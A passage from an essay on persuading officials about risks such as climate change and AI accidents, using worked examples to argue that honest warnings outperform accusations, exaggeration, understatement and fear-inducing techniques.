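The campaigner would persuade more officials if she could separate the two groups. With 100 officials of each kind, giving everyone the right talk would persuade 65 people (40 + 25), compared with 45 if she gave everyone the same talk. Even if she gave one person in five the wrong talk, she would persuade 57. She could sort them by offering a short, free briefing beforehand and seeing who avoided it, though some people would miss it only because they were busy.

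The break-even point moves if some people matter more than others. If the avoiders are senior officials, and winning over one of them matters as much as winning over two of the rest, the talks are equally valuable when two-thirds of the audience lacks evidence. In a ministry, the avoiders may well usually be senior, since senior people have often made decisions that they would have to disown.

All these percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for officials. But Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports a test on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, in which the effect of each message depended on what people already believed about climate change. Several messages made people do less of the tree planting that the researchers used to measure effort.

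### How warnings go wrong

If a campaigner who has read about motivated avoidance tells officials that they are in denial, she usually makes it harder for them to agree with her. Someone who changes his mind after such a charge appears to admit a character flaw as well as a mistake. In Lind's case, if the accusation raises the harm he suffers from a bad result from 10 to 15, he will take the test only if he thinks a repair has at least an even chance of working, where a one-in-three chance was enough before. The accusation may also be false, and an official with honest doubts will conclude that the campaigner isn't interested in his doubts.

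Exaggerating a risk can win less support overall than describing it honestly, though it is tempting because it often works at first. Suppose a campaigner believes there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious AI accident within a year. If she says so, she gains 20 supporters now and another 20 with an honest warning next year. If she says an accident is certain, she gains 30 now. Next year's warning then brings her only 5 if no accident has occurred, which is 90 per cent likely, and 20 if one has. Her expected total is 30 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20, or 36.5, compared with 40 for honesty. Exaggerating would gain her more only if she thinks she won't be able to warn anyone next year. People who believe that time has nearly run out are therefore the most tempted to exaggerate, so listeners have reason to check their claims with particular care.

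Understatement does harm too, because a scientist who privately fears extinction but speaks only of "challenges" withholds information that Marsh needs. Without exaggerating, she can say that extinction is possible, give her estimate and explain how uncertain it is.

Some techniques can change a person's mind without giving her any reason to change it. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages* notes ethical objections to health campaigns that deliberately frighten people to persuade them. These objections are much stronger when the fear comes from ominous music than when it comes from accurate information about a real danger, because the same music could make a film about a harmless technology just as frightening.

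An official who changes her mind for that kind of reason is also an unreliable ally. If Marsh introduces a bill because a film frightened her, she may withdraw it a month later because of a cheerful film from an AI company, and neither film will have helped her decide which one to believe.
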